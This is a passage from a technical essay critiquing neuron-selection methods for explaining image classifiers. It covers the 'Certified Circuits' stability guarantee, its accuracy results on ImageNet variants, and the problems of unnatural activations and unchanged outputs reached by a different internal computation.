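Repeating the selection takes little extra computation because the method can store each image's scores and reuse them. Finding one certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary one.

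### The guarantee for changed image sets

The method guarantees stability against a number of edits to the image set, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one image. The number is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6,

log(0.55) / log(0.6) = 0.598 / 0.511 ≈ 1.17,

so r = 1. The guarantee covers one edit to the 50 images.

The formula follows from a short argument. If two image sets differ by r edits, the same random deletions produce identical subsamples whenever they delete all the images that differ, which happens with probability pʳ. A channel's probability of selection can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

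τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

One edit can lower the probability by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one edit.

This argument shows that most subsamples would still select the channel. *Certified Circuits* states a stronger result, that the certified circuit itself stays the same, but the argument doesn't establish this. Suppose every subsample selects a certain channel, and someone adds an unusual photograph that keeps the channel from being selected in any subsample containing it. If the photograph appears in 40% of subsamples, the channel's share of the votes falls from 100% to 60%. The channel still has a majority, but a second run would abstain and drop it from the circuit. An edit could also raise a channel's share from 94% to 96% and add the channel to the circuit.

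Covering more edits requires deleting more images. With p = 0.6, even a threshold of τ = 1 covers only one edit. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers 59 edits, but each subsample then has 10 images on average from a set of 1,000 and usually none from a set of 50. Consistent with this, large values of r made circuits worse in experiments with 50 images per class, but with 1,000 images, certified circuits beat ordinary ones even at r = 59.

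A guarantee that covers one edit does not extend to replacing all 50 photographs. A direct test would be to select neurons using each of two separate sets of images and compare the lists. *Certified Circuits* comes close to this by repeating the search on photographs from other collections, and finds that certified circuits generally overlap more than ordinary ones. It also repeats the procedure on the same images with 40 random seeds. The average overlap between runs is 0.973 out of 1, so the random deletions add little noise.

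### Stable selections can still be wrong

If the base method scores neurons by activation, it will select neuron 4 of the four-neuron network in every subsample, and voting will identify that neuron as critical even though its output is the same for every class.

Voting can also discard both of two neurons that can replace each other. Suppose a search keeps neuron 3 and whichever of neurons 1 and 2 is slightly more active on the sampled images. If neurons 1 and 2 are each selected in half the runs, the method abstains on both. The certified circuit then contains only neuron 3 and preserves 0.5 of the logit, while any single run would have preserved 2.5. Abstaining shows that a neuron's selection is unstable, possibly because another neuron can replace it.

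*Certified Circuits* interprets many of the channels it abstained on as responding to spurious cues. For the class "digital watch", the channels it included responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it abstained on responded to hands and wrists. Leaving these out makes the explanation simpler, but if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, the omission also hides a weakness that the explanation should reveal.

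### Higher accuracy than the full network

*Certified Circuits* tested sufficiency on 100 ImageNet classes and on four sets of harder images. Each accuracy below is the best over the circuit sizes tried, followed in brackets by the share of channels kept.

| Test images | Full ResNet-101 | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
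| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The ImageNet row tests the circuit on the same 50 images per class used to find it, and the ImageNet-C row uses blurred copies of ImageNet validation photographs, so neither is a test on new images. The other three rows use new photographs, so their high scores are unlikely to come from memorising the selection images.

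Every circuit is scored only on images of its own class. A network that always predicted "African crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, including the most difficult photographs. The appendices compare scoring methods, random seeds and image-set sizes, and include a vision transformer, but they don't measure how often a circuit assigns its own class to images of other classes. They also don't test the effect of removing the selected neurons or compare them with matched random sets.

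The ImageNet-O row comes closest to a test of false positives. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built this collection from photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, keeping those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the classes anyway (also described in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021). *Certified Circuits* doesn't explain what counts as correct for photographs that belong to no class. If it is the class that ResNet-50 chose, then a higher score is worse, and the certified circuits repeat the mistake 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the full network.

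The accuracy of certified circuits also depends on how the base method scores channels. Certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82% with activation scores, and from 81% to 82% with scores based on each channel's rank. With activation scores, accuracy rose much more on some of the harder collections, from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A and from 36% to 54% on OOD-CV, but certified circuits based on relevance reached 94% and 93% on these two collections. Relevance favours channels that support the class, so a strict selection by relevance may remove much of the evidence for other classes, as in the zebra example. Averaging over subsamples doesn't fully explain the gain with relevance, because including every channel with more than half of the votes gave clearly lower accuracy than the stricter threshold.

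This doesn't prove that the certified circuits assign their own class to every image. Even if they don't, their higher accuracy than the full network isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. The full network is right on 78% of the ImageNet photographs and the certified circuits on 95%, so their predictions must differ on at least 17% of the photographs. On ImageNet-A, they differ on at least 87%. The full network classifies the zebra in shade as a horse, so a circuit that classifies it as a zebra can't explain that prediction.

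A better measure would be how often the circuit and the full network predict the same class, across images of all classes. Comparing their logits would be stricter, because two networks can predict the same class with very different margins.

### Activations that no image produces

Removing a neuron can damage a prediction both by losing the neuron's information and by giving later layers a combination of activations that no image produces. Removal tests assume that the damage comes from the lost information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such combinations are hard to avoid when an intervention changes neurons individually. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second neuron's value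 from the second image into the first produces (1, 1), which matches no image because it is 1.41 from the origin.

Such combinations are harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. They become a problem when they activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, three ReLU neurons feed a score that is positive for one class and zero for the other. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of the second class makes its score positive, as expected. But in one of the two cases, the whole score comes from a neuron that was inactive on every natural example.

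Ablation can create the same problem. Suppose neuron t detects texture, neuron f detects an outline, and f is at least as active as t on every image. Let the class logit be

y = 2t − 5·ReLU(t − f).

On a photograph with t = f = 1, the logit is 2. The second term is zero on every image, so differences in f between images never affect the score. But setting f to zero makes the second term −5 and lowers the logit to −3, while setting t to zero lowers it only to 0. A removal test would therefore rank f, the outline detector, above t, even though t supplies the whole score. Replacing f with a low average would lower the logit almost as much.

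When removing neurons activates one that was inactive, the activation may be the network's normal response to missing features rather than a problem. In the four-neuron network, removing neurons 1 and 2 lowers the logit by activating h = ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), which is inactive on images of the class. On images of other classes, where a₁ and a₂ average 0.1, h is also active, at about 0.8.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that measuring how far the changed activations lie from natural ones often fails to catch the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions worked only because of a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these interventions, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores fell below 0.5 because interventions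 that used the wrong mechanism tended to look more natural than the others.

Looking at later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen limited each one to the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

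In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. This suggests that the problem is uncommon in ordinary use, though the check can miss unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the search excluded the part of the activations most likely to carry the real signal. These interventions mostly copy or shift activations in language models, so the percentages may not apply to zeroing channels in an image classifier.

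A similar check would suit image classifiers. In the texture example, the term ReLU(t − f) comes from a neuron that outputs zero on every image unless f is removed, so if that neuron were held at zero, removing f would no longer do damage. The check is unnecessary for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because only averaging and one linear layer follow it and there are no later ReLUs to switch on.

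Keep-only tests disturb the network much more than removal tests. Keeping 20 of 512 neurons means replacing 492, so the score may be low because later layers receive unusual input, rather than because the 20 neurons lack evidence for the class. Random sets of 20 cause a similar disturbance, which is another reason to include them.

### The same output from a different computation

An unchanged output doesn't show that the network computed it in the same way. Khakzar and colleagues found that pruned networks could preserve an output through neurons that had been inactive before pruning. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, make the same argument about explanations that select pixels. They optimise directly for a standard test and check what happens inside the network.

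Zhang and Mcmillan used the pixel versions of the keep and remove tests. The insertion score is the average class probability when the image keeps only its highest-ranked pixels, and the deletion score is the average when it loses them. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. They searched for pixel selections with high insertion scores, first without constraints and then with rules that discourage changes to the network's activations. The table shows results for VGG16, with insertion and deletion measured on ImageNet.

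| Pixel selection | Insertion | Deletion | Change in late-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.729 | 0.185 | 3.619 |
| Silent neurons discouraged from activating | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.629 |
| All activations kept close to the original | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.755 |

The unconstrained search had the best insertion score and by far the largest change in activations. It also found supposedly important pixels in 93% to 98% of completely black images, depending on the network. Discouraging silent neurons from activating reduced that share to 0.4% or less.

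The unconstrained selections ranked first on the insertion test, but their deletion score of 0.185 was the worst of all the methods compared on that network and dataset. Using both output tests therefore reveals some problems that one alone would miss, although neither measures the internal computation.

Zhang and Mcmillan use similar activations as a practical proxy for an unchanged computation, but this proxy can be wrong. Hiding the background of a photograph should change the activations of neurons that detect backgrounds, even if the prediction never depended on those neurons. Averaging over thousands of neurons could also hide a small but important change.

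The measure needs adapting for selected neurons, because a keep-only test deliberately changes most activations. If the selection covers several layers, a researcher can compare each kept neuron's activation in the full and reduced networks on the same image. In the earlier example, where the search kept only a detector of missing stripes, that detector's activation rises from 0 in the full network to 1 in the reduced one, which shows that the output now comes from a different neuron.
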